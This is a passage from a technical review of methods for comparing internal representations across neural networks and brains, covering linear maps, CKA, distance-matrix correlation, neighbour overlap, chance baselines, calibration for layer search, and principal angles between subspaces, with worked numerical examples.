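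Something similar happened in two training runs of an image classifier. The truck pictures lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in the other. The runs had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which isn't small, so the example shows that equally good models can differ internally but doesn't show that models with nearly identical outputs do. The activations also had only two dimensions, and wider networks were more alike in separate experiments.

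In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved that a small enough average difference in logits does guarantee a nearly linear relation between the models' representations. Logit differences count unlikely tokens as much as likely ones. A small KL divergence also gives a guarantee, but a very weak one. If no token's probability is ever below τ in either model, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

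Another experiment trained student networks to imitate a teacher. On a small artificial dataset, students trained on KL divergence and students trained on logits both classified 99.9% of cases correctly, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. On pictures of birds, a linear classifier could recover attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's activations and, less accurately, from those of the logit students. On the KL students' activations, the classifier did barely better than guessing.

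Shared output is therefore a plausible alternative explanation at the last layer, but only if the two networks' predictions match in detail, including for unlikely tokens. Nobody has a comparable theorem for earlier layers, and results on simple networks suggest that none holds without further assumptions. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses networks that compute W₂W₁x, with hidden activations W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible Q, leaves the output unchanged. A linear map can predict the new hidden activations exactly from the old ones, even though the distances between the activations for different inputs can change almost arbitrarily. In one solution to a task about a hierarchy of items, Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant.

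These networks can also carry input information that the task doesn't need into the hidden layer and cancel it in the next step, so even a linear map can fail between networks with identical outputs. The training data determine the similarities between hidden representations only under extra constraints, such as requiring the smallest possible weights. Robustness to noise in the weights also requires task-specific representations, but robustness to noise in the input doesn't. So if two trained networks have matching distances between their hidden representations, the shared task alone doesn't explain the match, though common pressures in training might.

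Usama and Chang tested whether shared outputs produce the similarity between models, using 14 language models and 800 reasoning problems. For each pair of models, they compared CKA on the problems where the two gave the same answer with CKA on the problems where their answers differed. If shared outputs were the cause, CKA should be higher when the answers agree, but it was lower (0.906 against 0.951). Group size may explain part of the difference, because the groups varied in size and standard CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs.

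A researcher can also regress the predictions out of both models' activations before fitting the bridge. This makes sense only for earlier layers. At the last layer, the logits are a linear function of the activation and, under the diversity condition, determine it completely, so regressing them out would leave nothing to compare.

### A flexible map

A flexible map can predict even held-out data well if the source network has enough features that the map can combine to approximate the target's responses. Researchers can test for this with a model-recovery experiment, in which they take data from a known network, use several candidate networks to predict it, and check whether the network that produced the data scores highest. If a different candidate often scores highest, then a high score doesn't require the right structure.

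In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether prediction scores could identify a network's architecture under nearly ideal conditions. They used six image networks: three convolutional ones, a recurrent one, a transformer and one built from MLPs. Each served in turn as the target, and the candidates included a copy of the same architecture, usually trained from another seed. They recorded 3,000 noise-free units per target layer and predicted them with cross-validated ridge regression. The correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a different architecture had the higher median score. For example, CORnet-S best predicted some layers of ResNet18, which would wrongly suggest that ResNet18 has recurrent connections.

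CKA, which involves no fitting, ranked the true architecture first for every target, though some wrong candidates came close. It lost this advantage when Han and colleagues left out the exact architecture and asked only whether the target was convolutional or a transformer. With 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers as candidates, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily under both CKA and regression. The problem is therefore not limited to regression, because similarity in activations is a poor guide to how a network computes them.

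Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise. They used judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out, from a set of 1,854 photographs. They first fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments, giving each a full linear map that transformed its activations so that the similarities among pictures predicted people's choices. Each model in turn then generated artificial answers about as variable as people's. For each set of answers, they fitted new maps to all 20 models, including the one that had generated the answers, and compared how well the models predicted answers about new pictures. They ran 600 simulations for every dataset size, using 30 random samples for each of the 20 generators.

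| Judgments used for fitting | Candidates | How often the true model won |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand | 20 | below 20% |
| About 100,000 | 20 | below 50% |
| 4.2 million | 20 | below 80% |
| 4.2 million | 30 | about 70% |

With 20 candidates, guessing would pick the right model 5% of the time, so the scores carry information. But even after 4.2 million judgments, a wrong model predicted best in more than a fifth of the simulations. With 30 candidates, the best predictor had the right type of training objective only 73.7% of the time.

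Differences in the number of parameters don't explain the errors. Avitan and Golan reduced every model to 500 dimensions, so that every map had 500 × 500 entries, and recovery did not improve. The errors were systematic, and a version of CLIP was selected far too often. Models were hardest to recover if fitting them to human judgments had greatly changed their distances or left them with many active dimensions. The regression penalty may contribute to this because it pulls each map towards leaving the activations unchanged, which puts a model that needs a large change at a disadvantage even on data it generated itself.

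Stricter maps identified the true model more often but predicted people's judgments less well, so choosing the map with the best prediction score means choosing the one that is worst at telling models apart. Avitan and Golan warn that the size of the effect may not carry over from behaviour to neural recordings. The problem is probably milder for two language models, since each input gives thousands of noiseless values instead of one noisy choice. The experiments by Han and colleagues are the closer comparison, and regression was mostly right in them.

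How researchers train the map also matters. Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a trainable map. A map trained for success on the task need not reproduce the target's activations. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that stitching with such maps could make a layer appear more similar to other layers than to itself, because the maps produced activations unlike any the target normally has. *NinaXander* cites experiments in which stitching worked between images and recordings of birdsong, and even from randomly generated vectors arranged in clusters. Clusters are enough because the map only has to send each one to the region that the target associates with a class. Fitting the map to the target's actual activations avoids this failure, but failed attempts to insert mapped activations show that accurate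 predictions don't guarantee that the target model can use them.

Testing on new kinds of input also helps. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used data from a simulated zebrafish whose wiring the researchers knew. An automated search found models with the best accuracy so far on held-out data of the same kind, but these models failed on new kinds of stimuli and missed the true mechanism.

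### A few dominant directions

A bridge can also score well by predicting only part of the target correctly, like the earlier map that predicted just the first of two units. R² alone doesn't show which part the bridge predicts.

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a way to see which directions a prediction recovers. Their targets were brain scans of eight people who had each viewed the same 515 pictures several times. The researchers split the repeated scans into halves, predicted each half from the other, and noted which directions the predictions spanned. Averaging over many splits gave a list of directions u₁, u₂, …, each with a weight for how consistently it reappeared. Next they predicted the same scans from a source, either another person's brain or a vision model. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the predictions,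 the recovery of direction u_j is

‖Qᵀu_j‖²,

which is 1 if the predictions can vary fully along u_j and 0 if they can't vary along it at all. A weighted average over the first k directions, for k from 1 to 10, gives the recovery profile.

The first three directions held 88.6% of the total weight, so a source could score well while recovering little else. Other people's brains recovered 0.96 of the first direction and 0.87 of the first ten on average. Nakamura and colleagues found 29 pairs in which a trained vision model and an untrained copy of it predicted the scans about equally well. The average difference in accuracy was 0.0024, but the trained models' average recovery was higher by 0.149. Two human brains with nearly equal accuracy usually differed in recovery by less than 0.035, and 23 of the 29 model pairs exceeded that.

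This is good evidence that matches can differ even when accuracy is equal. High recovery is weaker evidence of a good match, because recovery measures whether the predictions vary along a direction, not whether they are right.

The method would need adapting for two language models because, without noise, repeated measurements would give every direction the same weight, including thousands that may not matter. In the sentence-length example, the average recovery would be 0.5, since the predictions vary fully along length and not at all along feature b. For a real model, copies trained from different seeds could replace the repeated scans, and the directions they recover from one another would form the list.

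Language models show signs of the same problem. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compared coordinates associated with particular behaviours across models, using the same number of randomly chosen coordinates as a control. It did this for two kinds of coordinate.

| Canonical correlation between models | Behaviour-associated | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest pair of directions, first kind | 0.938 | 0.667 |
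| Strongest pair of directions, second kind | 0.974 | 0.817 |
| Average over all pairs, first kind | 0.515 | 0.222 |
| Average over all pairs, second kind | 0.648 | 0.233 |

Even among random coordinates, the strongest correlation was 0.82, so a single strong match between two models is weak evidence of shared structure. The average correlation separates behaviour-associated coordinates from random ones much better, and it was more than twice as high for the behaviour-associated coordinates.

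The scores in *Linear operators between language model families* depended more on the target model than on the source. Five source models predicted GPT-2 with a residual R² of 0.37 to 0.47, but the five that predicted OLMo-1B reached only 0.14 to 0.21. This pattern suggests that the score also reflects how easy the target is to predict, not only how well the two models match. GPT-2 may have more of its variance in directions that are easy to predict, though nobody has tested this.

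### Controls of equal capacity, and planted signals

A control for the map's flexibility has to fit an equally flexible map. One option is to replace the source network's activations with random features of the same width. Another is to keep the source activations but break their correspondence with the target's, for instance by shifting a time series, and then refit the map from scratch.

In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained Pythia models to arrange 627 sentences as people's brain scans do, which raised their CKA with the scans from 0.10 to 0.34. Other models, trained towards noise or towards scans shuffled across sentences, still reached a CKA of up to 0.31 with the real scans. Depending on the setting, 83% to 92% of the score did not depend on the match between sentences and scans. The remaining 0.03 to 0.07 was statistically reliable, so there was a real correspondence,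 but it was far smaller than the full score suggested. Part of the baseline is predictable. With n inputs, a shuffled target of rank k scores about k/n against the real one, which here gives 128/627, or 0.20. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that wide layers inflate scores in a related way.

Keeping the same number of directions from each model doesn't always make a comparison fair. In *Linear operators between language model families*, larger Qwen models seemed to predict GPT-2 slightly worse when each was reduced to its 768 main directions, with scores falling from 0.580 to 0.547. But those directions held 98.6% of the smallest model's variance and only 75.7% of the largest model's. When every model kept 85% of its variance instead, scores rose with model size, from 0.512 to 0.572.

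Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, used eight language models to predict brain recordings of people following speech or films. The study compared the models with many controls, including random features of equal dimension, shifted series, shuffled text and simple properties such as word rate. Positive scores on held-out data were common, but in two of the datasets only 67 of 432 combinations of model, layer and measure beat every available control.

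That standard is strict, but if the real features were no better than the nine controls, they would still come first by luck in about a tenth of the 432 combinations, or 43. Coming first in 67 is therefore not an impressive excess, especially as the combinations share data. However, some of the controls were themselves altered language-model features, such as activations computed without the preceding sentences. The original features could lose to one of those and still share structure with the brain.

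When controls remove nearly all of the bridge's score, we also need to test whether the procedure can find a real match, which we can do by planting one. In the sentence-length example, we could add the same new feature, with variance 1, to both models. After we remove length, the target has only the planted feature and feature b left, so the bridge should explain 50% of the variance. A score near zero would mean that the procedure removes real matches.

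In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026), Jia planted a signal in simulated data, and it passed all four stages of a demanding test. Recordings from repeated runs of one brain dataset also passed the stage that compares patterns across recording sites. No language model passed any stage. Since the test can give a positive result, the models' failure is informative. But a strong planted signal shows only that the test can detect strong signals. Finding out what size of match it would miss would require planting weaker and weaker signals until it no longer detected them.

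### The case for calling linear information structure

Some researchers would reject the distinction between predicting well and sharing structure. They would say two networks have the same structure, in the only sense that matters, if a linear map can reconstruct each network's activations from the other's. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines similarity in terms of a chosen family of maps, which represents what an observer can do with the activations. Two representations are similar for that observer if each can be reconstructed from the other with a map from the family, and the similarity score is the lower of the scores for the two directions. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) reaches a related position by showing that several existing measures amount to an average, over many possible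 quantities, of how well linear readouts from the two networks agree.

This definition has several advantages. The next layer of a network begins with a linear step, so the network could readily use any information that a linear map can extract. The definition also requires researchers to state which maps they allow, and it excludes one-way matches, such as the network with a single unit that copies one of A's units. Linear availability is also exactly what matters to someone who wants to move a probe between models.

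Under this definition, the four rivals don't necessarily make agreement between networks unreal. Common input can explain why two networks both encode length, but the agreement is still real because both kept information they could have discarded.

But calling this agreement "shared structure" doesn't justify stronger claims. In the sentence-length example, the score of 0.9 in both directions shows at most that both models encode length linearly. Networks A and D also meet the definition, despite their different shapes. An average over all possible readouts can be high even when the networks disagree on the one readout that someone cares about. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* itself stresses that whether two representations are equivalent depends on the observer, since they can differ for linear maps and be equivalent for more flexible ones.

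A network may also not use the information that is linearly available in it. Usama and Chang trained probes to detect from one model's activations whether it would answer correctly, and applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time. When the researchers removed the directions that the probes relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed. They conclude that the models share this information without using it. The evidence is thin, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Probes that weak may have found the wrong directions, and removing those would change little even if the models did use the information.

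## Comparing relations among inputs, with chance removed

Two networks, such as A and D, can arrange the inputs differently even when a linear map between them predicts well in both directions. To compare the arrangements directly, researchers can measure how far apart each network places every pair of inputs, then compare the two sets of distances. This method doesn't require fitting a map, so it avoids overfitting.

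### Three measures and five inputs

Distance-matrix correlation, also known as representational similarity analysis (RSA), uses all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs. The researcher lists the distances between them in each model and correlates the two lists, usually by rank:

RSA = corr(rank(D_X), rank(D_Y)).

A score of 1 means that both models put the pairs in the same order from closest to farthest.

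Linear CKA, which earlier sections used without a formula, compares dot products instead of distances. After subtracting each column's mean, the researcher computes

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of (x_i · x_j)(y_i · y_j) over all inputs i and j. CKA is therefore high when pairs of inputs with a large dot product in one model also have a large one in the other.

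The third measure, mutual nearest neighbours, ignores how large the distances are. It takes the k nearest neighbours of each input in each model and averages the share they have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) Σ_i |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k,

where N_X(i) is the set of input i's neighbours in model X.

Here is an example with five inputs and two models that have one unit each.

| Input | Source | Target | Nearest input in both models |
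|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | −6 | 4 |

Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap with k = 1 is 1. The other two scores are much lower. In both models the closest pairs are 1–2 and 4–5, but the farthest pair is 1–5 in the source and 3–5 in the target, and the rank correlation over all ten pairs is 0.20. Both columns already have a mean of zero and XᵀY is −65, so CKA is 65²/(94 × 134) = 0.34. The target has inputs 4 and 5 on the other side of inputs 1 and 2, and input 3 much farther out, which changes most of the distances but none of the nearest neighbours.

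### How far the measures disagree in practice

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, tested 24 similarity measures on models whose differences they had largely created themselves. In one test, they trained some models on correct labels and others on partly or fully random ones. A good measure should then rate two models from the same group as more alike than two from different groups. In another, some models could learn from a feature that gave away the answer. They also checked whether the measures followed differences in the models' predictions. These are the results for BERT, a language model, on film reviews:

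| What the measure should detect | CKA | Distance correlation | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different predictions | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Correct or random training labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Reliance on the giveaway feature | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Amount of altered training text | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Distance between layers of one model | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

(The first and last rows are rank correlations. The others measure how well the scores separate pairs from the same group from the rest. A perfect score is 1, and with five groups of five models chance would be about 0.17.)

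All three measures can distinguish near layers from distant ones, but neighbour overlap is best at detecting the giveaway feature and worst at detecting random labels. No measure was best throughout. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs.

Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully control what the models learned, so some low scores may be due to the test itself. They also used only the last hidden layer of each classifier. Still, their results are a good reason to distrust a claim that two models are similar if it rests on a single measure chosen without justification.

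### Why unrelated layers score above zero

A similarity score is also hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated models would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that for CKA, this baseline depends on the width of the layers. If a source unit and an unrelated target unit each have variance 1, their covariance in a sample of n inputs is rarely exactly zero, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). CKA's numerator sums these squares over every pair of units, so for layers of widths d_s and d_t it averages d_s·d_t/(n − 1).

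The denominator grows more slowly, and the score for unrelated layers of width d on n inputs is roughly proportional to d/n when d is much smaller than n. For random activations that vary equally in all directions, the score is about d/(n + d), so two unrelated layers of width 4,096 would score about 0.8 on 1,024 inputs.

In a very wide space, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each model's table of dot products has large values on the diagonal, where each input is paired with itself, and small values everywhere else. Any two such tables look alike, which inflates CKA. This also happens when the models share a real signal. For random activations that share even a weak signal, the paper proves that CKA approaches 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed. The corrected version of CKA avoids most of the inflation by leaving out the diagonal.

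Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the baseline but doesn't remove it. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared the middle layers of language models on 200 sentence beginnings. After shuffling, CKA still averaged 0.316.

Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If the models are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among the input's k neighbours in the other, so the expected overlap is also k/(n − 1), regardless of the models' width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.0098. The highest score that Huh and colleagues found between language and vision models was 0.16, which is about 16 times this baseline, even though it looks low.

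Distance-matrix correlation has an expected score of zero when the inputs are shuffled, because a shuffle is equally likely to match a given pair of inputs with any other pair. Picozzi measured 0.001.

In the five-input example, the average over all 120 possible shuffles is 0.25 for CKA, 0.25 for neighbour overlap and 0 for distance correlation. The CKA of 0.34 is therefore hardly above chance. The perfect neighbour overlap is much less likely to occur by chance, since only two of the 120 shuffles produce it.

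### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 layer pairs between them. If the chance scores of these pairs were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper models still have more pairs that could score highly by chance. In simulations with random layers, the best CKA score rose as the number of layers per model went from 2 to 128.

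Testing every layer pair separately doesn't solve this. At the usual 5% level, about 51 of the 1,024 pairs would pass by chance, and the researcher would then report the best of them.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for width and depth with a single procedure:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same new order for all its layers, recompute every score and keep the highest again.
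3. Repeat the shuffle several hundred times, and find the value τ that only 5% of all these maxima, including the real one, exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

For example, with a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, the calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.17. The shuffled scores come from layers of the same width as the real ones, so they are inflated by the same amount, and each is the best of the same number of attempts. Shuffling every layer in the same order preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, which determines how much searching can raise the best score.

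### What remained of convergence

The researchers then re-examined the claim that networks become more alike as they become more capable. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all, on 1,024 pictures and their captions. The models' widths ranged from about a fifth to eight times the number of inputs, so the chance baselines must have differed greatly from pair to pair.

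| Measure | Correlation with language ability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Similarity after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in CKA was largely an effect of size, but the trend in shared neighbours was not, and it also appeared when the researchers replaced the pictures with videos. Another version of CKA, which counts only inputs that are close together and takes into account how close they are, showed no agreement after calibration. The researchers conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

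A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a much weaker one. It also measures whether similarity grows with ability, not whether any similarity exists. When Picozzi applied the same kind of calibration to 35 pairs of language models from different families, CKA kept 74% of its value. Its raw scores had risen from 0.35 to 0.73 with model size, and some of that apparent growth was again inflation, but the models did have a good deal in common. Similarity is probably easier to find between two language models given the same text than between a language model and a vision model.

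### Which inputs, or at what distance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, published in September 2026, disputes the conclusion that only local relations converge. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA covers all pairs and depends on numerical values. Comparing the two measures changes both properties at once, so it can't show which one matters.

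To separate them, the researchers needed a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores the size of the distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build it, one goes through the pairs from closest to farthest and links each pair unless its inputs are already connected, directly or through others. The tree always has n − 1 links for n inputs, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

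In the five-input example, the source's tree consists of the links 1–2, 4–5, 2–3 and 3–4, and the target's of 1–2, 4–5, 1–4 and 2–3. Three of the four links match, so the score is 0.75. (Two unrelated trees share 2/n of their links on average, which is 0.4 here but only 0.002 with 1,024 inputs.)

On the same 204 pairs of models, with the same calibration, tree overlap was always above chance and generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. The researchers conclude that convergence extends to the global structure of the data.

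But the tree also depends heavily on local structure. If no two distances are equal, the link from an input to its nearest neighbour is always part of the tree, and such links make up more than half of it. A high correlation between the two measures is therefore partly a result of how they are defined. In the five-input example, the three matching links are exactly the nearest-neighbour links. The one link that joins the two groups of inputs is different in each model, so the score of 0.75 reflects no agreement about the global arrangement. A better test would leave out the nearest-neighbour links and count the rest. The paper does acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

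Next, the researchers required the distances to agree as well. They divided each model's distances by a typical large distance in that model, and gave every shared neighbour or link the weight

exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / t),

where d_X and d_Y are its rescaled lengths in the two models. A small t makes the requirement strict.

| t | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
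|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The local and global scores fell at almost the same rate. The increase with model size also flattened at both scales as t became smaller. The scales differed mainly at the strictest settings. At t = 0.0001, 89.7% of the pairs were still above chance on the neighbour score, but only 40.2% were on the tree score. Results for videos and text were similar.

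This supports the paper's main objection, since whether a measure compared identities or distances mattered far more than whether it was local or global. But it doesn't show that the models' distances differ greatly. The shares kept at t = 1 and t = 0.1 are roughly what we would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10% to 20%. Even that agreement may not be impressive, because distances in spaces with many dimensions tend to be nearly equal anyway. Still, t = 0.01 is stricter than most people would require for calling two arrangements similar, since a link counts only if its lengths match to within a percent or two.

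### What else can beat a shuffle

Both papers test the null hypothesis that the two models are unrelated. Any property that both models pick up from the inputs is enough to reject it, including text length and the other surface features in the previous section.

Agreement on coarse categories alone can raise neighbour overlap far above chance. Suppose two models only sort 1,024 items into the same 20 equal categories, and pick each item's ten neighbours at random within its category. Their overlap would be about 10/50, or 0.20, which is higher than the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported.

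A larger pool of items makes this explanation easier to test. With 15 million items, sorting into the same 20 broad categories would give an overlap of about 0.00001, but Koepke and colleagues found 0.008 between an image model and a language model. So those categories alone can't explain the agreement in their data, though they might explain much of the agreement in small pools.

Another way to tighten the test is to shuffle only within groups, such as texts of the same length or topic, though the researcher has to know which groups matter. The shuffled scores then include any agreement the grouping produces, so the unshuffled score can exceed them only if the networks also agree within groups. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also recommends restricted shuffles for grouped inputs, because the p-value assumes that all pairings of the inputs are equally likely when there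 is no real relation.

### The shared part of the distances and the rest

Picozzi went a step further and asked what the agreement between models contains. This analysis used the models' outputs instead of their activations. For two contexts i and j, a model gives next-token distributions p_i and p_j, and the distance between them is

d_ij = 2 arccos Σ_a √(p_i(a) · p_j(a)),

where the sum runs over the tokens a. The distance is zero if the two distributions are identical and largest if they have no token in common. Each model's distances use only its own vocabulary, so the tokenizers don't have to match.

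For ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers, these distances had an average rank correlation of 0.88 on ordinary text. For distances between middle-layer activations, the correlation was 0.62. Picozzi removed the part of the agreement between outputs that similar character sequences could explain and, separately, the part that a simple predictor based on word sequences could explain. At least 98% of the agreement remained each time, so it was not a by-product of spelling.

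Picozzi then averaged the models' tables of ranked distances to get a shared part, and regressed this out of each model's table to get that model's residual. To test whether the shared part or the residual carries information from one model to another, Picozzi described each prompt by its distances to 40 anchor prompts and trained a probe to classify the prompts into eight topics.

| Distances used | Tested on the same model | Tested on another model |
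|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.4% | 65.9% |
| Residual only | 40.7% | 9.1% |

A probe that used only the shared part was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. The residual is more than noise, since it also predicts the topic far more often than chance within its own model. But each model seems to encode this extra information differently.

The residual fails to transfer partly because of the method. If the average includes all the models, their residuals add up to zero, so where one model's distance is above the average, others must be below it. This pushes the residuals of different models towards opposite patterns and may explain why accuracy fell below chance. Computing the average without the two models under test would remove the effect. The successful transfer of the shared part is not affected by this problem, although an average over several models is also less noisy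 than the distances from a single model.

The shared part has less to do with meaning than the topic probe might suggest. On ordinary text, its correlation with the distances from a separate model of sentence meaning was 0.044. On prompts whose next word answers a factual question, the correlation was 0.44, but prompts about the same kind of fact also shared a template. After Picozzi removed the similarity in wording, the correlation was 0.23.

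Braun and colleagues showed that models with matching outputs can be organised differently inside. Picozzi built two small models with identical outputs, and the hidden-layer similarities in one had a correlation of −0.21 with those in the other.

### Comparing whole profiles of scores

Each comparison so far has produced one score for a pair of layers or models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing how a system's scores vary across many targets as well. The study used scans of ten people watching short videos and 47 image and video models.

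They started from the finding that ordinary scores could not separate the best models. For most regions of the visual cortex, several models with different designs and training scored about as well as the leader. They counted a model as equivalent to the leader if its score lay within the leader's 95% bootstrap interval over the ten people, so some of these models might prove different with more participants. With linear maps, the best models predicted almost every region at least as well as another person's brain did, so these scores could not distinguish them. The main analysis used distance-matrix correlation because the best models did not reach this level on it.

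For a layer with activations φ and N brain regions with activity ψ₁, …, ψ_N, the alignment pattern is the list of scores

α(φ) = [M(φ, ψ₁), M(φ, ψ₂), …, M(φ, ψ_N)],

where M is the similarity measure. A brain region has a pattern too, which comes from comparing that region in one person with every region in another. To judge a model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, one correlates the model's pattern with the pattern of V1 itself.

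Suppose one person's V1 scores 0.9 against another person's V1, and 0.6 and 0.4 against two later regions. Two models both score 0.5 against V1. The first scores 0.3 and 0.2 against the later regions, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.6. The models are equally good by the ordinary standard, but only the first model's scores fall in the later regions, as V1's do. The second may contain a mixture of features that helps predict any visual region.

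Brain patterns differed between regions but were consistent across people. Models with equivalent scores often had clearly different patterns, and none matched a region's pattern as well as other people's brains did. The V-JEPA 2 video models had the highest scores overall but low pattern similarity for most regions. When Höfling and colleagues required a model to be equivalent to the best one in both score and pattern similarity, few candidates remained for most regions.

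The correlation between patterns ignores their overall level, so a model with uniformly poor scores can still have the right pattern. The correlation can therefore only supplement the ordinary score. Matching the pattern is also a demanding standard, because it compares a model with another member of the brain's own species. A model that falls short may still share some structure with the brain.

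The same test could work for two language models, with layers in place of brain regions. A copy of the target trained from another random seed would provide the reference. Layer 10 of the copy, for example, has a profile of scores across all the target's layers, and a source layer that corresponds to layer 10 should have a similar profile. But neighbouring layers are so alike that most profiles would be smooth curves with a single peak, and two such curves can correlate strongly even if they peak at different, nearby layers. The source layer's profile should therefore match the reference for layer 10 better than the references for layers 8 and 12.

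## Comparing subspaces: the ATLAS study

Distances show how two networks arrange particular inputs. A coarser comparison is whether two sets of activations vary along the same directions. The few directions that account for most of the variation span a subspace, like a line or a plane in a larger space. Comparing two subspaces makes sense only if they lie in the same space. Two sets of activations from one layer of the same model always do, but for two different models researchers must first construct common coordinates.

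### Principal angles

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on, which gives k angles for two k-dimensional subspaces. Two adjacent walls of a room share the vertical line where they meet, so their first angle is 0° and their second is 90°.

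In practice, the angles come from a singular value decomposition. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning subspaces A and B, the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the principal angles. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) summarises them by the mean squared cosine:

overlap = (1/k) Σ cos²θ_i = (1/k) tr(P_A P_B).

Here P_A = Q_A Q_Aᵀ is the projection onto A, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in A and removes the rest. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 when every vector in one is perpendicular to every vector in the other. For the two walls it is 0.5.

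The average angle between two subspaces can hide large differences among the individual angles. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* points out that even well-matched subspaces often have tiny leading angles and a few large ones at the end.

### What chance would give

Suppose A is fixed and B is a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, with no direction favoured. The projection P_B always has trace k. Averaged over all possible choices of B, it can't favour any direction, so the average must be a multiple of the identity matrix I, and the trace makes that multiple k/d. Therefore

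E[overlap] = (1/k) · tr(P_A · (k/d) I) = (1/k) · (k/d) · k = k/d.

In other words, a random subspace captures on average k/d of any vector's squared length. For k = 6, the chance level depends heavily on d:

| Dimension d | Chance overlap, 6/d | Angle with that squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.002 | 87° |
| 43 | 0.14 | 68° |
| 23 | 0.26 | 59° |
| 12 | 0.50 | 45° |

Simulations are consistent with this. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found an average angle of 88.7° between small random subspaces of a residual stream with about 4,000 dimensions.

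A mean angle of 35° would therefore be extremely unlikely by chance in 3,072 dimensions. In 12 dimensions it is only ten degrees below the angle expected by chance, though only about one random pair in a hundred would have a mean that low. In eight dimensions, any two six-dimensional subspaces have a mean angle of at most 30°, even if they are unrelated, because they must share at least four directions and so four of their six angles are 0°.

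Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because real activity is stronger in some directions than others, and unrelated subspaces can overlap just because both include those directions. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* accounts for this by drawing random subspaces according to the covariance of the recorded neurons, so directions with more activity are drawn more often.

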